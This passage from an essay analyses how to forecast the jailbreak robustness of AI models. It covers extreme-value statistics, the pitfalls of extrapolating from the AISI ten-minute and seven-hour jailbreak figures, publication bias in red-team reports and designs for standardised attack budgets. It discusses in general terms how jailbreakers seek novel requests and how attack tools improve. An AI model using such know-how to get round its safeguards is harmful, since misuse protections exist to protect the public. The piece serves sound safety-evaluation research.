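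The forecast relies on *extreme-value statistics*, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The largest values in a big sample often follow one of a few standard curves, so a forecaster can fit a curve to the riskiest test questions and extend it. One such curve is

share of questions with −ln *p* below *x* ≈ *C* × *x*^*a*,

where *C* and *a* are fitted constants. Among *N* questions, the riskiest is roughly the one for which this share equals 1/*N*. Its −ln *p* is therefore proportional to *N*^(−1/*a*).

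Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test questions has *p* = 0.01%, so −ln *p* is 9.2, and *a* is about 3.3. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then halves −ln *p*:

| Number of questions | −ln *p* of the riskiest question | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1.15 | 32% |

The original test would most likely show no failures, even though the riskiest of a million similar questions would produce a failure about a third of the time. This resembles the power law for repeated attempts, but here the number of different questions grows while each question's *p* stays the same.

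In the paper's experiments, the forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as the researchers had tested. The paper leaves several improvements to later work, including estimating uncertainty and checking whether the test questions represent the most dangerous ones. Scott Niekum's *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* instead trains models so that their failure rates are easier to predict, according to a summary by Pulse Augur.

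All such forecasts depend on future questions resembling past ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but a jailbreaker looks for requests unlike any in the test, and one new technique can raise *p* for thousands of requests at once. Jones and colleagues discuss searching for failures directly, as red-teamers do, and suggest comparing the two approaches because they rest on different assumptions. They also propose tracking the highest *p* in real traffic as it arrives, so that a developer could update its forecast soon after users began trying something new.

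### From seven hours to 12,000

The UK AI Security Institute's figures of ten minutes and seven hours, for systems released six months apart, show how badly a forecast can go wrong when there is too little data. Seven hours is 420 minutes, so the time to find a universal jailbreak increased 42-fold. If it increased at the same rate for another year, or two more periods of six months, the next figure would be

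7 × 42 × 42 = 12,348 hours,

about six years of full-time work. A year after that, it would be almost 22 million hours. The same curve extended backwards implies that a system released six months before the first would have taken about 14 seconds to break.

A straight line also fits two points perfectly. It adds 6 hours and 50 minutes every six months, which gives about 21 hours after a year. The choice of curve changes the forecast by a factor of about 600, and the data can't show which curve is right.

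Luck matters as well. Suppose each figure came from a single search, and that an expert was equally likely to succeed in every minute of it. Search times would then follow an exponential distribution, and the ratio of two such times varies enormously. If both systems were equally hard to break, the second would still take more than *r* times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 19, that is 5%. A measured ratio of 42 is therefore compatible, at 90% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere between

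42/19 ≈ 2.2 and 42 × 19 ≈ 800.

Starting from seven hours, the forecast for a year later would range from about 34 hours to more than four million.

Even if the measurements of these two systems were perfect, they wouldn't show how defences in general are improving, because the systems may come from different companies and both figures are for biological misuse. The change from reusing a public jailbreak to inventing one also happens only once, so it can't produce another 42-fold increase.

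Attackers' tools improve too. If a defence became ten times harder to break between the two tests while new tools made experts five times faster, the measured time would only double. If the tools improved faster than the defence, the measured time would fall. Automated search can speed up attacks suddenly, because a program may be able to do overnight what used to take an expert days.

### What red-team records leave out

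Adding more published results wouldn't necessarily help, because successful attacks are much more likely to become public than failed ones. Suppose 20 red-teamers each spend up to 40 hours on a model, and one finds a universal jailbreak after five. If only that person publishes, the model appears to take five hours to break. Counting everyone's time gives

19 × 40 + 5 = 765 hours per success.

Secrecy can also make a model look safer than it is, for example when a company doesn't disclose a serious jailbreak its own staff found.

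The number of reported jailbreaks depends on how many people look for them. A famous new model may attract thousands of attackers in its first week, while an obscure one with worse defences attracts a handful. Reports fall when people move on to the next release, which can make it look as if the defences have improved. The dispute over flaws in ordinary software had the same problem.

Old attacks make new models look more robust than they are. Companies block famous prompts, so running a fixed list of them on each new model would mostly measure how well companies keep up with that list. The attacks' success rate could fall almost to zero even if a competent attacker could still break each new model just as quickly.

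The target may also change during the test. A company can add a filter to a hosted model without changing the model's name, so two red-teamers who report on "the same model" a month apart may have attacked different systems. Definitions change too. If a group required a universal jailbreak to work on 75% of requests in one report and only 50% in the next, it would find more of them even if the models were identical.

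Image researchers have dealt with some of these problems. For each model, the RobustBench leaderboard lists the result of its standard attack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured. It also marks models for which the standard attack may be unreliable. One defence from 2020 had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under the standard attack, but only 7.40% under a more persistent one. Later attacks can therefore correct old scores, and forecasters who use the corrected figures avoid overrating defences that were poorly tested at first.

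### A record that could support a forecast

Jailbreak researchers could build a similar record by giving every attacker the same budget of expert hours, money or computing power, and recording failed attacks as well as successful ones. *Risk Under Pressure* uses computing power, which puts different kinds of attack on one scale and reveals differences that success rates alone don't show. Failed attempts are informative if the record includes how long they lasted. When search times are exponentially distributed, the best estimate of the average time to a jailbreak is the total time all attackers spent divided by the number of successes, as in the 765-hour example.

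Testers also need to repeat their tests on old models. Suppose experts take the following times, in hours, to find a universal jailbreak:

| | With 2026 tools | With 2027 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 10 | 2 |
| 2027 model | 100 | 20 |

Testing only the current model with current tools each year would show the time doubling from 10 to 20 hours. The full table shows that the defence became ten times stronger and the tools five times more effective. A forecaster could then predict the two separately, which matters if one is about to slow down. Testers would need continued access to old hosted models, which companies eventually withdraw. Models with published weights are easier to keep as a fixed reference, though they have no hosted filters.

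FAR.AI's leaderboard already does part of this. Because Timm and colleagues used the same toolkit on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, they could tell that protection had improved in biology but not elsewhere. They plan to add new models as companies release them and to revise the test periodically. Scores from before and after each revision won't be comparable unless they also run the new version on some old models. They have put off adaptive attacks until later versions. Until then, the leaderboard can't track progress at the two companies with the strongest defences, because both already score zero.

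Adaptive attackers are harder to standardise, since they are supposed to do whatever works. A test can set their budget and still let them choose their method. Using several independent teams would show how much the result depends on who is attacking.

Forecasters already make yearly predictions about AI. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reviews one such survey, which also has a 2026 edition. A useful question about jailbreaks must specify the subject, the budget and the definition of success. For example, forecasters could predict how many of ten independent teams will jailbreak the best-defended model available in June 2028. Each team would have 200 hours and any tools it likes, and would succeed if it found one attack that gets usable answers to 75% of a fixed set of biology requests. Counting successful teams gives a result even if most fail, while timing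 the fastest jailbreak would measure only the winner.
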